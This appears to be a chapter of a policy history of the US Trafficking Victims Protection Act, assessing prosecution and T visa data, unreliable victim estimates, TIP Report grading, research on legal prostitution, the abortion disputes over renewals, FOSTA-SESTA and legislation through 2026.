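Nobody knows whether the TVPA reduced trafficking. To find out, researchers would need reliable counts of victims from before and after 2000, and they have neither. As late as January 2026, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Human Trafficking Data Collection Activities, 2025* (2026) stated that the bureau could not estimate from its data how common trafficking is in the United States. Officials can count only what governments do about it: traffickers convicted, visas granted, victims helped and laws passed.

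### Prosecutions and convictions

Federal enforcement grew between 2013 and 2023, the period for which the bureau gives a continuous series. These are some of its figures:

| Fiscal year | Suspects referred to federal prosecutors | Suspects prosecuted | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,893 | 1,030 | 616 |
| 2016 | 1,974 | 1,093 | 771 |
| 2019 | 2,091 | 1,235 | 837 |
| 2020 | 2,198 | 1,343 | 658 |
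| 2022 | 1,912 | 1,656 | 1,118 |
| 2023 | 2,329 | 1,782 | 1,008 |

Referrals rose by 23 percent and prosecutions by 73 percent, so prosecutors seem to have become readier to take the cases that reached them.

Most of these cases have little to do with the TVPA, though. The bureau's definition of trafficking includes the sexual exploitation of children and the transport of people for illegal sex, which older laws already covered. Of the 1,160 defendants charged in federal court in 2023, only 183 were charged under the chapter on slavery, forced labour and sex trafficking, to which Congress added its new crimes in 2000. A quarter of those 183 were women and 94 percent were American citizens, so they had little in common with the gangs taking women out of Russia that first caught Michael Horowitz's attention.

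The State Department uses a narrower count. *Inside the 2025 TIP Report*, a summary by PACT, an American group that works against child trafficking, puts it at 289 convictions in fiscal 2023 and 210 in 2024. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted more than three times as many for 2023.

The two counts even move in opposite directions in some years, so people can cite official figures to argue either that the law is working or that it isn't. The State Department's *2020 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2020) shows prosecutions falling for the second year in a row and convictions falling too. The bureau's figures show both rising in fiscal 2019, the year that report should cover. For 2023, the State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2024) shows convictions rising, while the bureau's figures show them falling by a tenth.

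Sex cases far outnumber labour cases. The bureau estimates that police recorded 2,950 trafficking incidents in 2022, 81 percent of them sex trafficking, which leaves about 560 involving forced labour. Federal labour convictions rose significantly in the period covered by the 2024 report. The fall in convictions the following year came almost entirely from sex trafficking cases, so labour convictions probably held roughly steady.

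The imbalance may reflect where police look more than where trafficking happens. Most large cities have officers who work on prostitution, but few have any who inspect farms. That would support Janie Chuang's complaint that the campaign drew attention away from other work, although police were arresting people for prostitution long before the coalition existed.

States now punish trafficking as well. Among the states that report to the bureau, prison admissions for trafficking rose from 631 in 2019 to 916 in 2023, and 2,220 people were serving sentences for it at the end of 2023. State definitions of trafficking vary, so these figures are hard to add to the federal ones.

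### T visas and the victims officials found

The government has not reached the annual cap of 5,000 T visas in recent years. Figures from CAST (2026), the Los Angeles service organisation that opposed the House bill in 2008, show how far applications have outrun decisions:

| Fiscal year | Applications received | Applications decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,702 | 1,353 |
| 2022 | 3,070 | 2,104 |
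| 2023 | 8,598 | 2,819 |
| 2024 | 15,332 | 4,389 |
| 2025 | 37,177 | 3,760 |
| 2026, first quarter | 7,248 | 335 |

Even if officials had approved every application they decided, they would have stayed below the cap of 5,000 in each full year. In 2025 they approved 1,398 victims, 28 percent of the cap. In the first quarter of 2026 they approved 157, a pace of about 630 for the year.

Mark Krikorian had feared that the T visa would become an open-ended immigration category, but slow processing and the visa's conditions have kept down the number granted. Applications rose 22-fold in four years, which is too fast for an increase in trafficking alone to explain. Lawyers may have become better at recognising victims, and some applicants may have turned to the T visa because other routes were closed to them. CAST, which campaigns for victims, blames the government for the backlog, but its table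 cannot show how many of the waiting applications are sound.

Counts of victims are patchier still. Between March 2001 and September 2005, the government certified fewer than 900 foreign victims as eligible for benefits, according to *Human Trafficking* (2006) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2025) announced that its agencies helped more than 800 victims in fiscal 2024. These figures count different groups, so the fourfold rise from the early rate of about 200 a year doesn't necessarily show an improvement. Certification applied only to foreign adults willing to help investigators, while a Homeland Security agent can help any victim.

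The State Department's *2021 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2021) also recorded a rise in the number of victims served by organisations with federal grants. These organisations can help victims who never speak to the police, so their numbers may be a better guide to need, but the numbers also depend on how much money Congress provides. Freedom Network USA's *Flying in the Face of Survivors* (2026), a report from an alliance of service providers, describes the dismantling of services from January 2025. A fall in the number of victims served after that would be poor evidence that fewer victims need help.

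### From 50,000 a year to 14,500

The TVPA's figure of 50,000 women and children brought into the United States each year matches the top of the 45,000 to 50,000 range in a 1999 study for the CIA by Amy O'Neill Richard, a State Department analyst. The State Department estimated 18,000 to 20,000 people in its 2003 TIP Report and 14,500 to 17,500 a year later. These later estimates also included men, so the drop for women and children alone was even steeper.

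Officials had changed their estimate, which fell by two-thirds in four years. Nobody claimed that trafficking itself had fallen that much. By July 2006, the Congressional Research Service's *Trafficking in Persons* (2006) gave only the top of the range, "as many as 17,500".

GAO examined the government's estimate that 600,000 to 800,000 people worldwide are trafficked across borders each year. The intelligence agency that produced the estimate would show outside experts only a one-page summary of its method. One person had interpreted and classified the data without fully documenting how, so others might not be able to reproduce the estimate.

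The method was weak even as designed. The agency in effect averaged other people's estimates, which used different definitions and mostly unpublished methods, instead of estimating the number of unreported victims directly. Averaging can cancel out random errors, but if most of the original figures are too high, the average will be too high as well. The estimate also left out trafficking within countries and covered a single year, so it could not show whether the problem was growing.

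Some published figures changed meaning as they passed from one organisation to another. A Cambodian group reported 80,000 to 100,000 trafficked women and children, but the document it cited gave this as the number of sex workers in the country. The distinction might matter little to an abolitionist, but it matters under the TVPA's definition of severe forms of trafficking.

GAO also compared the number of victims found with the number estimated. At the estimated rate of 14,500 to 17,500 people a year, traffickers would have brought between 65,000 and 79,000 people into the United States over four and a half years. The government certified fewer than 900 victims in that period, which is at most 1.4 percent of the lower total and 1.1 percent of the higher one. Congress's estimate of 50,000 a year would reduce the share to 0.4 percent. The comparison is rough because children did not need certification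 and some adults could stay in the country by other means.

If the true number of victims was about 16,000 a year, officials certified one in 80. A ratio this low could mean that they were bad at finding victims. That is plausible, because victims fear both their traffickers and the police, officers sometimes deported people before a support organisation could reach them, and adults had to cooperate with prosecutors.

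The official estimate could also be wrong. If officials were certifying one victim in ten, 200 certifications a year would imply 2,000 victims, and the estimate would be eight times too high. The ratio of certifications to estimated victims is the same whether the estimate is right or wrong. If it is right, the government should spend much more on detection, but if it is too high, the government might do better to spend the money on the victims it already knows about.

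To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence of the detection rate that is independent of the estimate. One method compares separate lists of victims. If half the people on a shelter's list also appear on a police list, the police may be finding about half of all victims. But shelters get many of their clients from the police, which makes the overlap misleadingly large, and victims who appear on no list may differ considerably from the rest.

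The Attorney General conceded in a June 2006 report that the 14,500 to 17,500 figure might be too high. McGaha and Evans, in *Where Are the Victims?*, call the mismatch a "credibility gap". The figures can neither support nor refute the claim that tens of thousands of victims went unrescued every year.

### Foreign governments and the TIP Report

The strongest evidence that the TVPA changed anything comes from other countries' laws. When the State Department began grading governments in 2001, fewer than 10 percent of countries had made trafficking a crime. By about 2012, around 70 percent had. But the Palermo Protocol also required its members to pass such laws, so the American grades cannot account for all of the increase.

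In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) tried to separate the two influences. They followed about 160 countries from 2000 to 2011 and recorded when each one banned all trafficking, for sex and for labour, with minimum sentences of three to five years. In their main analysis, 107 countries did so. They used a Cox model to estimate what made a country without such a law more likely to pass one in a given year.

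Countries in the TIP Report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law in any given year as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a 4 percent chance each year, a figure invented for illustration, a country in the report would have a chance of about 15 percent. After five years, their chances of having a law would be roughly 18 and 56 percent. The estimate is imprecise, since the published standard errors are compatible with anything from about two to seven times as likely.

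Bad grades had more effect than good ones. Countries on the lowest tier were seven to eight times as likely as ungraded countries to pass a law in a given year, and those on the watch list just above it were nearly five times as likely. Tier 2 countries, which received milder criticism, were less than twice as likely, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Even Tier 1 countries were about three times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to keep their grade. A first demotion to the watch list or below doubled the chance that a country would pass a law by the third year.

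Kelley and Simmons found little sign of the obvious alternative explanation, that the State Department graded countries that were about to act anyway. The department mainly added countries to its reports when it had more information about them and their trafficking problem looked worse. The governments it criticised also tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made them slower to legislate. The results held when the researchers controlled for ratification of the Palermo Protocol, and when they excluded European Union members, which had their own duty to pass such laws.

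The researchers do not claim to have proved causation. By 2009 the TIP Report covered nearly every country, so the comparison with ungraded countries depends heavily on the early years. The researchers also relied partly on the TIP Reports to identify which countries had passed laws, and a new law in a graded country may have been easier to notice. Neither problem seems large enough to explain an effect of this size, especially since the differences between tiers do not depend on ungraded countries.

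Individual cases support the same conclusion. After the department put Jamaica on the lowest tier in 2005, the Jamaican government set up an anti-trafficking police unit and carried out raids that led to nine arrests. Japan, which went on the watch list in 2004, tightened the rules for the entertainer visas that traffickers had been using and stopped treating victims as criminals. In 2008 Pakistan's interior ministry issued a press release taking credit for the country's removal from the watch list. Kelley later developed the argument in her book *Scorecard Diplomacy*, and Brookings' *Scorecard diplomacy* uses her data to map the spread of trafficking laws up to 2014.

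The record of the TIP Report so far supports Horowitz's view that publicity matters more than sanctions. American aid on its own had little effect on whether countries passed laws, and by 2005 presidents had imposed trafficking sanctions on only eight countries, most of them already under American sanctions for other reasons. But officials told GAO that the report worked because it combined public criticism with a possible economic penalty, so the threat of sanctions may have influenced governments even though presidents rarely imposed them.

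The grades were often hard to defend. Staff in the State Department's regional bureaus described "horsetrading", in which the trafficking office raised one country's grade in return for lowering another's. Senior officials in that office acknowledged that politics sometimes affected the grades. France was on Tier 1 in 2005 although its police were arresting, jailing and fining victims. Only two of the 24 Tier 1 assessments that year clearly explained how the country met the standard of punishing sex trafficking as severely as other grave crimes.

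The department was no more rigorous in deciding which countries to include. It required at least 100 victims, but it included one country after a junior diplomat informally surveyed the brothels there, and kept it in over the ambassador's objections. Estonia stayed in after a study funded by the American embassy found about 100 confirmed victims over four years.

The State Department also grades its own government. ATEST (2025), an alliance of American anti-trafficking groups, points out that the department's 2025 report put the United States on Tier 1 while describing a fall in federal prosecutions and a "significant decrease" in convictions.

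Unfair grades can still change behaviour, because a minister will want to get off the watch list whether or not the country belongs there. The quickest way off may be to pass a law and arrest a few people. Kelley and Simmons measured laws, not enforcement. Worldwide prosecutions rose from 9,460 in 2013 to 18,774 in 2023, according to USGLC, a group that campaigns for foreign aid and credits American support for the increase. More countries sending in figures could explain some of the rise, and the rise does not show that fewer people became victims.

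### Legal prostitution and trafficking

The State Department's 2005 TIP Report claimed that legal or tolerated prostitution nearly always increases trafficking. Bush's prostitution policy was based on this belief, but the report cited no evidence for it. When GAO looked for research on the subject, it found few comprehensive studies apart from one for the European Parliament. That study concluded that prostitution law was not the only influence on the number of victims and that better data were needed.

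Better-known evidence came eight years later, in *Does Legalized Prostitution Increase Human Trafficking?* (Cho, Dreher and Neumayer, 2013). The paper begins with two opposing effects of legalisation. The first, the scale effect, is that the market grows because some buyers and sellers no longer fear arrest. If the share of trafficked women stays the same, their number grows too. The second, the substitution effect, is that the trafficked share should fall, because a legal brothel risks its licence by using trafficked women and can recruit others more easily.

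Suppose 10,000 people sell sex in a country and traffickers control 20 percent of them, or 2,000. After legalisation, the market grows to 15,000. If the trafficked share drops to 10 percent, the number of victims falls to 1,500. If it drops only to 15 percent, the number rises to 2,250, even though each person in the trade is less likely to be a victim. Both sides of the feminist dispute could be right about the direction of the effect they emphasise, but we cannot tell from theory which effect is larger.

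Cho and colleagues compared up to 150 countries and found that those with legal prostitution had larger reported inflows of trafficking victims. The result held across different statistical models and was not driven by a single region. The Monkey Cage's *Legalized Prostitution Increases Human Trafficking* (2013), a post on a political science blog, adds that a closer look at Sweden, Germany and Denmark supported this finding.

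The study's weak point is that it measures reports of trafficking. It used a United Nations index that scores countries from 0 to 5 according to how often 113 institutions, such as governments, charities and news organisations, named them as destinations between 1996 and 2003. GAO had explained in 2006 that the index counts the institutions that report trafficking, regardless of whether an incident involved five victims or 500. A country can get a high score because its press is free and its charities are active.

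That is a serious problem here because many of the countries with legal prostitution are rich democracies, where trafficking is more likely to be noticed and more migrants want to go anyway. Statistical controls for wealth and democracy help, but they cannot fully correct for unmeasured differences in reporting. The index also combines eight years into a single score, so the researchers could not compare a country before and after it changed its law. Cho and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

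Other studies have produced conflicting results. Akee and colleagues looked at pairs of countries and found, in their main analysis, that prostitution law made no difference to whether anyone reported trafficking between them. Cho and colleagues reply that this method records only whether trafficking exists, not how much there is. Jakobsson and Kotsadam studied 31 European countries and found more trafficking where prostitution was legal.

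The evidence slightly favours the abolitionists on the number of reported victims. It does not establish the State Department's claim that legalisation nearly always increases trafficking, and a ban could harm people who sell sex in other ways. These studies also provide little evidence about the law abolitionists want, which punishes buyers but not the women who sell sex.

### Weitzer's moral crusade

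In *The Social Construction of Sex Trafficking* (2007), Ronald Weitzer, a sociologist at George Washington University, called the coalition's campaign a moral crusade, a movement that treats a practice as an unqualified evil, presents the worst cases as typical and exaggerates their number. He argued that religious conservatives and abolitionist feminists had made doubtful claims about prostitution and trafficking, and that the government had then adopted them as policy. He cited the rapid fall in the official estimates as one reason to distrust the figures.

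Much of this holds up. GAO's auditors, who had no stake in the feminist dispute, had already found that officials could not substantiate the worldwide estimate or the claim about legal prostitution. The evangelical leaders' June 1999 letter had also given a figure for the sex trade that was twenty times the upper end of the State Department's 1998 estimate.

Melissa Farley, the psychologist who founded Prostitution Research & Education, replied in 2005 to an earlier attack by Weitzer on research like hers. She argued that prostitution harms women indoors as well as on the street, so he was wrong to treat the worst street conditions as a special case. If she is right, the abolitionists' moral argument does not depend on there being a large number of trafficking victims. MacKinnon's argument about poverty and consent does not depend on that either.

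Other answers to Weitzer are that hidden crimes always produce poor statistics, and that a bad estimate of the number of victims does not make the known victims any less real. Government analysts also produced several of the figures he criticised, so campaigners who quoted them were more credulous than dishonest. The label "moral crusade" describes how a movement argues and leaves open whether it is right, since plenty of good causes, including the campaign against the slave trade, have been moral crusades.

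His criticism most weakens the case for policies whose justification depended on the numbers. A law that punishes people who force others into prostitution or farm work is justified even if there are 2,000 victims a year. Requiring AIDS charities to oppose prostitution is harder to justify, because it probably hinders HIV prevention somewhat and relies on an effect that the government had not shown to exist.

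### The law's results and the coalition's share

Congress would probably have passed some trafficking law without the evangelical–feminist alliance. Clinton's directive of March 1998 had already pointed towards new crimes and legal status for victims, and Wellstone and Slaughter had their own bill. The United States would also have needed such a law to ratify the Palermo Protocol, which it ratified in 2005. New crimes and some kind of visa were therefore likely within a few years, though the alliance may well have brought them sooner by securing Dick Armey's promise of a vote.

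The alliance can most plausibly claim credit for the tier system and its sanctions, which grew out of the religious freedom act. A bill closer to the Clinton administration's wishes might have required the State Department to report on trafficking abroad without threatening any country's aid. How much less that bill would have achieved depends on whether foreign governments were reacting to the grades or to the threat of losing aid, and researchers have not separated the two effects. If governments reacted mainly to the grades, a weaker bill that still ranked countries could have achieved nearly as much.

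The coalition deserves less credit for protecting workers outside the sex trade, because the bill its religious leaders first endorsed left them out. Officials, service organisations and legislators such as Wellstone deserve more of the credit for the convictions of people who held farm workers or domestic servants by force.

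## Abortion, online platforms and lapsed renewals, 2011–2026

In 1999 the coalition's members avoided discussing abortion in their joint work. They could do this while campaigning for a law, but the officials who ran services under it had to decide what medical care to pay for. In 2011 a dispute over one of those decisions delayed the renewal of the TVPA.

### The bishops' grant

Certified trafficking victims can get the same federally funded services as refugees. These include contraception, as well as abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In 2006 the Department of Health and Human Services chose the US Conference of Catholic Bishops to oversee services for victims nationwide. The bishops had said in their proposal that their subcontractors could not use the money for abortions or contraceptives, or for referrals for either. Some officials were uneasy about this,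 but the department preferred the bishops' proposal to the only other one, from the Salvation Army.

Over more than five years the bishops received about $16 million and worked through more than 100 organisations. Groups that offered abortion or contraception could take part, but the bishops would not reimburse them for those services. In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts sued the department for letting the bishops impose their religion on contractors and victims. A federal judge ruled for the ACLU in 2012, but the contract had ended by the time of the appeal, so the higher court dismissed the case as moot.

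The Obama administration had changed the rules by then. In May 2011 the department announced a "strong preference" for applicants that would give victims the full range of legal gynaecological and obstetric care. The bishops applied anyway. The review panel gave their proposal its second-highest rating, but in October the department chose three other organisations.

Chris Smith called the decision "pro-abortion favoritism". That summer he and his Senate counterparts had introduced bills to renew the TVPA, each with more than 40 cosponsors, but after the decision progress stopped and the law's authorisation ran out. In December Smith introduced a new version with a conscience clause, which would have stopped the government from denying money to a group that refused, on religious or moral grounds, to provide a service or refer people for it. Its 16 cosponsors, all Republicans, were too few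 to pass it but could block agreement on any other bill.

Congress's authorisation to spend money on the TVPA's programmes lapsed, but the crimes the act created and the T visa have no end date, so news reports that the act had expired were only partly true. Congress can go on funding a programme without an authorisation, but the programme is then easier to cut, and lawmakers lose their regular occasion to revise it.

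### Bewley's explanation

Elizabeth Bewley (2014), in *A New Form of "Ideological Capture"*, argues that the original campaign made this conflict likely. Abolitionists had turned trafficking into an issue about women and sex, which made it easier for abortion to enter the debate. They had also put conservative evangelicals and Catholics, most of whom opposed abortion, in leading positions. Bewley takes the phrase "ideological capture" from Janie Chuang, who used it to describe what abolitionists had done to trafficking policy, and warns that opponents of abortion might do the same.

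In January 2011 people working with Live Action, an anti-abortion group, posed as sex traffickers at a dozen or more Planned Parenthood clinics and filmed the staff. Planned Parenthood said that most of the videos were doctored, but it fired a New Jersey manager who had advised a supposed trafficker on getting medical examinations for underage girls without alerting the police. A feminist letter signed by Planned Parenthood's president had helped Smith's bill in 2000. Smith now said he was appalled to watch the organization's staff offer abortions for trafficked girls as young as 13.

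Both sides argued in terms of consent. Steven Wagner, who had run the health department's trafficking programme under Bush, wrote that a woman under a trafficker's control cannot give informed consent to an abortion. He argued that the operation helps only the trafficker, who gets her back to work sooner. The ACLU replied that traffickers control women partly by withholding reproductive care, so a survivor who makes her own medical decisions is regaining control of her life.

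Wagner's reason for doubting a woman's consent is a serious one if she is still with her trafficker, but it mostly doesn't apply to the many women in federally funded programmes who had already got away. Nobody knows how many women the dispute affected, because the department did not count requests for abortion or contraception.

Bewley's account explains why so many of the TVPA's champions cared about the bishops' grant, which was worth about 4 percent of the anti-trafficking money authorised that year. It explains the timing less well, because that depended on a new administration's grant rules and a presidential election a year away. Conservatives could blame Obama's officials for breaking the truce on abortion, while liberals could say the bishops had already done so in 2006 by writing Catholic teaching into a federal contract. The campaign also failed to get its clause into the law,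 so "capture" is a strong word for it.

### The renewal of 2013

Negotiations restarted after the 2012 election, when Marco Rubio, a Republican senator from Florida, decided to back a renewal without the conscience clause. He and Patrick Leahy cut authorised spending by a third, but their first attempt failed because Tom Coburn of Oklahoma still objected to the cost. In February 2013 Leahy attached the renewal to the bill renewing the Violence Against Women Act, which Congress had also combined with the original TVPA. He used a type of amendment that other senators generally cannot amend, to prevent anyone from adding a conscience clause.

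The Senate accepted Leahy's amendment by 93 votes to 5 and passed the combined bill 78 to 22. Rubio voted for the trafficking renewal but against the combined bill. Concerned Women for America, the Family Research Council and the bishops complained about the missing clause, and in the House, Smith and 137 other Republicans voted against the bill.

Smith, the TVPA's chief sponsor, had therefore voted against renewing it. People involved in the negotiations told Bewley that the conscience clause was still his main objection. In his speech that day, Smith criticised other things, including a cut to the State Department's trafficking office. Many of his colleagues disliked the domestic violence provisions. Neither the 138 votes against the bill nor the unanimous Senate vote of 2000 is a good measure of how many members opposed or supported the trafficking law itself.

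Bewley advised campaigners to time the next renewal for just after a presidential election and to pay more attention to forced labour outside the sex trade. She also suggested splitting the money for victims into one part for health care and another for housing, training and legal help. The bishops could then run the second part without violating their beliefs.

### The Senate deadlock of 2015

Abortion became a point of dispute again in 2015, two years before the next renewal was due. The Justice for Victims of Trafficking Act, sponsored by John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, would charge people convicted of trafficking and related crimes $5,000 each and put the money in a fund for victims. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in February. In March, Democrats began to object that the bill applied the Hyde Amendment to the fund. The amendment, renewed every year in spending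 bills since the 1970s, bars federal money from paying for most abortions.

Republicans pointed out that the wording had been in the bill since January and that Democrats on the committee had voted for it. They saw it as the usual restriction, with the usual exception for rape. Democrats answered that the Hyde Amendment had always applied to taxpayers' money that Congress appropriated each year, and that extending it to fines paid by criminals, in a fund meant to last several years, would set a precedent.

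Democrats blocked the bill in several votes, with Republicans falling short of the 60 they needed. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, then refused to hold a vote on Loretta Lynch, Obama's nominee for attorney general, until the Senate had dealt with the trafficking bill, which delayed her confirmation for weeks.

The settlement in April closely resembled Bewley's suggestion, though there is no evidence that the negotiators had read it. Offenders' payments would go to services other than health care. Money for victims' medical treatment would come from funds for community health centres, to which the abortion restriction already applied. Democrats could say that they had not extended Hyde to a new kind of money, and Republicans could say that no public money would pay for abortions outside the usual exceptions. The Senate passed the bill 99 to 0 on 22 April and confirmed Lynch the next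 day. The House passed it 420 to 3, and Obama signed it in May.

While senators argued about abortion, the act also made a change that abolitionists had wanted for years. It extended the federal crime of sex trafficking to people who patronise or solicit a trafficking victim, making clear that buyers could be convicted as well as sellers. Prosecutors still had to prove coercion or that the victim was a child. Congress also added advertising to the crime, a first step towards the law it passed three years later.

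### What FOSTA-SESTA changed

By the 2010s much of the American sex trade advertised online, and the best-known site was Backpage. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post. The law blocked most private lawsuits and state prosecutions over those posts, but not federal criminal charges. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled against three young women who had sued Backpage because traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors. The judges suggested that the remedy lay with Congress.

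In January 2017 Senate investigators reported that Backpage had deleted words from advertisements that suggested a girl was under age, then published the advertisements. Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in the House, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced another in the Senate with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Congress combined the two bills into a law commonly called FOSTA-SESTA, after their initials.

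The law lets victims sue a website in federal court if the site's own conduct amounts to sex trafficking, which includes profiting from a venture while knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating the trafficking. State prosecutors can bring charges for conduct that would break the federal law.

Congress also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the defendant promoted the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregarded the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

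This crime does not require coercion. Suppose a 30-year-old woman who works for herself advertises on a site whose owner set it up to help people sell sex. She is not a victim of a severe form of trafficking under the TVPA, because nobody has deceived or threatened her, but the owner could still go to prison. In 2008 abolitionists had failed to get a federal crime covering pimps who did not use coercion, and the one they got in 2018 applied only to websites.

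### The argument over the law

Supporters argued that Congress had written Section 230 to protect internet companies from liability for posts they could not reasonably check, and that a company that knowingly profited from trafficked children did not deserve the same protection. Victims could sue a motel that knowingly rented rooms to a trafficker, and supporters said they should also be able to sue a website that knowingly sold him advertisements. Large internet companies opposed the bill at first, but their trade association began supporting it in November 2017, after the Senate sponsors changed the wording.

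Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, answered that the government could already prosecute Backpage. They also expected the law to affect far more speech than it targeted. A website usually cannot tell from an advertisement whether someone is coercing the woman in it, so a cautious company will remove everything about commercial sex, including safety advice. Another company might stop checking its advertisements, since liability depends partly on what it knows.

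Sex workers' groups said the internet had made sex work safer because workers could check a client's references, warn each other about violent men and work without a pimp. They argued that a woman who could no longer advertise online would still need the money and might look for clients on the street. Abolitionists doubted that screening protected anyone very well and thought easy advertising had enlarged the trade and brought in more victims.

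The House passed the bill by 388 votes to 25 on 27 February 2018, and the Senate by 97 to 2 on 21 March. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who had helped write Section 230, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, cast the two votes against it.

There was considerable disagreement about the law despite these majorities. Before the final vote, 107 House members had voted against the amendment that added the Senate's provisions on civil suits and state prosecutions. The Justice Department had warned that applying parts of the law to past conduct raised constitutional problems. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted for the law, then cosponsored a bill in December 2019 to study whether it had harmed sex workers. Members with doubts in 2018 could express them only by voting against a bill with "sex trafficking" in its title.

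### Use and effects

The government closed Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before Trump signed the law. Prosecutors relied on older laws against money laundering and using interstate business to promote prostitution. The seized assets later paid for a $200 million fund for people trafficked through the site, which ATEST (2026) counts among the government's main recent achievements. The case therefore provides most of the best evidence that federal action against a website can help victims, but it did not need the new law.

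In a 2021 review of the law, GAO found that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once, in a 2020 case against the owner of a site that had tried to replace Backpage. Officials said this was because the provision was new and older charges worked well. No victim had yet won damages under the civil provision for that crime. GAO also reported that sites had moved abroad after Backpage closed, which made it harder for investigators to get records and find victims.

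The effects on people who sell sex are harder to measure. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, and other sites tightened their rules, so the law clearly changed what people could post. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' organisation, most of the roughly 100 respondents who worked online said they had become less financially secure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The organisation recruited respondents through its own networks and had no comparison group, and Backpage closed at almost the same time. The survey is therefore good evidence that some people suffered, but it cannot show how many, or how much of the harm the law caused.

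Courts have since interpreted the law narrowly. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California held that victims can sue a website only if it knowingly took part in trafficking, so failing to remove illegal posts is not enough. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the new crime against a First Amendment challenge. It read "promote or facilitate" as roughly equivalent to aiding and abetting, which should protect a site that publishes safety advice. The law's supporters and opponents probably both assumed a broader reading than judges have accepted, but websites had already removed a lot of material by the time the courts ruled.

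### The 2020 boycott

Organisations that served victims had complained about the direction of policy since the Bush years, but they had usually kept working with whoever was in power. In January 2020, many refused to attend a White House summit that Ivanka Trump hosted for the TVPA's 20th anniversary. The New Republic's *The Trump Administration Finally Broke the Anti-Trafficking Movement* reports that most of the country's major anti-trafficking groups stayed away.

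Their main reason was the treatment of immigrants. Martina Vandenberg of the Human Trafficking Legal Center said that the administration had produced the largest backlog of T visa applications in the programme's history, the most denials, and the fewest approvals in nearly a decade. Jean Bruggeman of Freedom Network, which had more than 60 member groups, objected to an almost exclusive focus on sex trafficking, especially of minors. She said that most survivors of labour trafficking were immigrants and that they were becoming less willing to ask for help.

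Soon after the summit, Reuters reported that the Justice Department employees' union had complained about how grants were awarded. The union said officials had funded weaker applicants over ones that outside reviewers had scored higher, including groups that had opposed Trump's policies. One recipient, Hookers for Jesus, ran a safe house in Nevada whose manual required residents to take part in religious activities. The director responsible for the grants said she had chosen on merit. Liberals were now making a charge similar to one conservatives had made against an earlier administration in 2011, when they complained that officials had ignored reviewers' scores to punish a Catholic organisation.

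The New Republic's headline is exaggerated. The article names no evangelical organisation among those that stayed away, and the absentees it quotes mostly worked with immigrants or victims of forced labour. They had more in common with the pragmatic coalition that Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas described than with the abolitionists. The boycott ended the service organisations' practice of appearing with every administration, but it did not separate religious conservatives from abolitionist feminists.

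### Legislation in 2025 and 2026

Congress renewed the TVPA's programmes through several laws signed in December 2018 and January 2019. It renewed some of them again in January 2023, but did not reauthorise the health department's victim services, which include the national hotline, or the State Department's trafficking office. By February 2026, according to ATEST, these authorisations had been expired for four years.

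Congress had not lost interest in the subject, as its record since 2025 makes clear:

| Measure | Main purpose | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking Survivors Relief Act | Lets survivors ask courts to clear some federal convictions for crimes their traffickers forced on them | Law |
| Epstein Files Transparency Act | Ordered the release of files on Jeffrey Epstein, whom the government had charged with sex trafficking | Law |
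| Renewed Hope Act | Adds 200 posts for identifying children in images of sexual abuse | Law, 2026 |
| Enhancing Detection of Human Trafficking Act | Trains Labor Department staff to recognise trafficking | Sent to the president, October 2026 |
| Epstein Files Transparency Act II | Lets survivors and state attorneys sue the Justice Department over the files | Passed the House, December 2026 |
| Senate renewal of the TVPA | Renews lapsed programmes | Passed the Senate as part of a defence bill; the House did not accept it |
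| House renewal of the TVPA (H.R. 1144) | Renews programmes and adds housing for survivors | Approved in committee, July 2025 |

Smith introduced H.R. 1144 with Kweisi Mfume, a Maryland Democrat, and named it after Frederick Douglass. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote. FastDemocracy's *Frederick Douglass Trafficking Victims Prevention and Protection Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025) lists cosponsors as different as Wagner and Sarah McBride of Delaware, the first openly transgender member of Congress. OSV News' *Bipartisan duo announces new anti-trafficking caucus in Congress* reports that the bill was still awaiting a vote at the end of July 2026, when Smith and Mfume announced the caucus. It seems not to have received one by early December.

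The bill has apparently been delayed because none of the people who control the schedule treats it as urgent. Opposition to its contents cannot easily explain the delay, since the House passed an earlier version by 414 votes to 11 in February 2024, and the Senate did not act on it. Abortion does not seem to be the obstacle this time either. *US bishops back human-trafficking legislation* (Catholic World News, 2026) reports that the Catholic bishops restated their support for H.R. 1144 in March 2026.

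The second Epstein bill had that urgency. Texas Public Radio's *Bill allowing Epstein survivors to sue the Justice Department passes in the House* (2026) reports that its supporters used a discharge petition to bypass Republican leaders and force a vote, which they won 419 to 4. The Justice Department still opposed the bill, saying it would require officials to break court orders and reveal victims' names. Even a majority that large was little indication of whether the government would carry out the policy willingly.

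### The trafficking office and its report

The executive branch's anti-trafficking work has changed more than the law. ATEST says that the State Department's trafficking office lost more than half its staff in the year before February 2026, including specialists who wrote the TIP Report. Marco Rubio, who had rescued the TVPA's renewal in 2013, was the secretary of state in charge of the office. The department merged it into another bureau, and the administration had not appointed the ambassador meant to lead it. The administration had also closed a $47 million programme at the US Agency for International Development that worked in 24 countries, and cancelled more than $500 million in Labor Department grants to combat forced and child labour.

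Some of ATEST's members receive such grants, so they have a financial interest in them. But the alliance credits the administration with blocking more imports made with forced labour and writing bans on such goods into trade agreements. It also notes that the cabinet-level task force on trafficking had not met since February 2024, when Biden was president.

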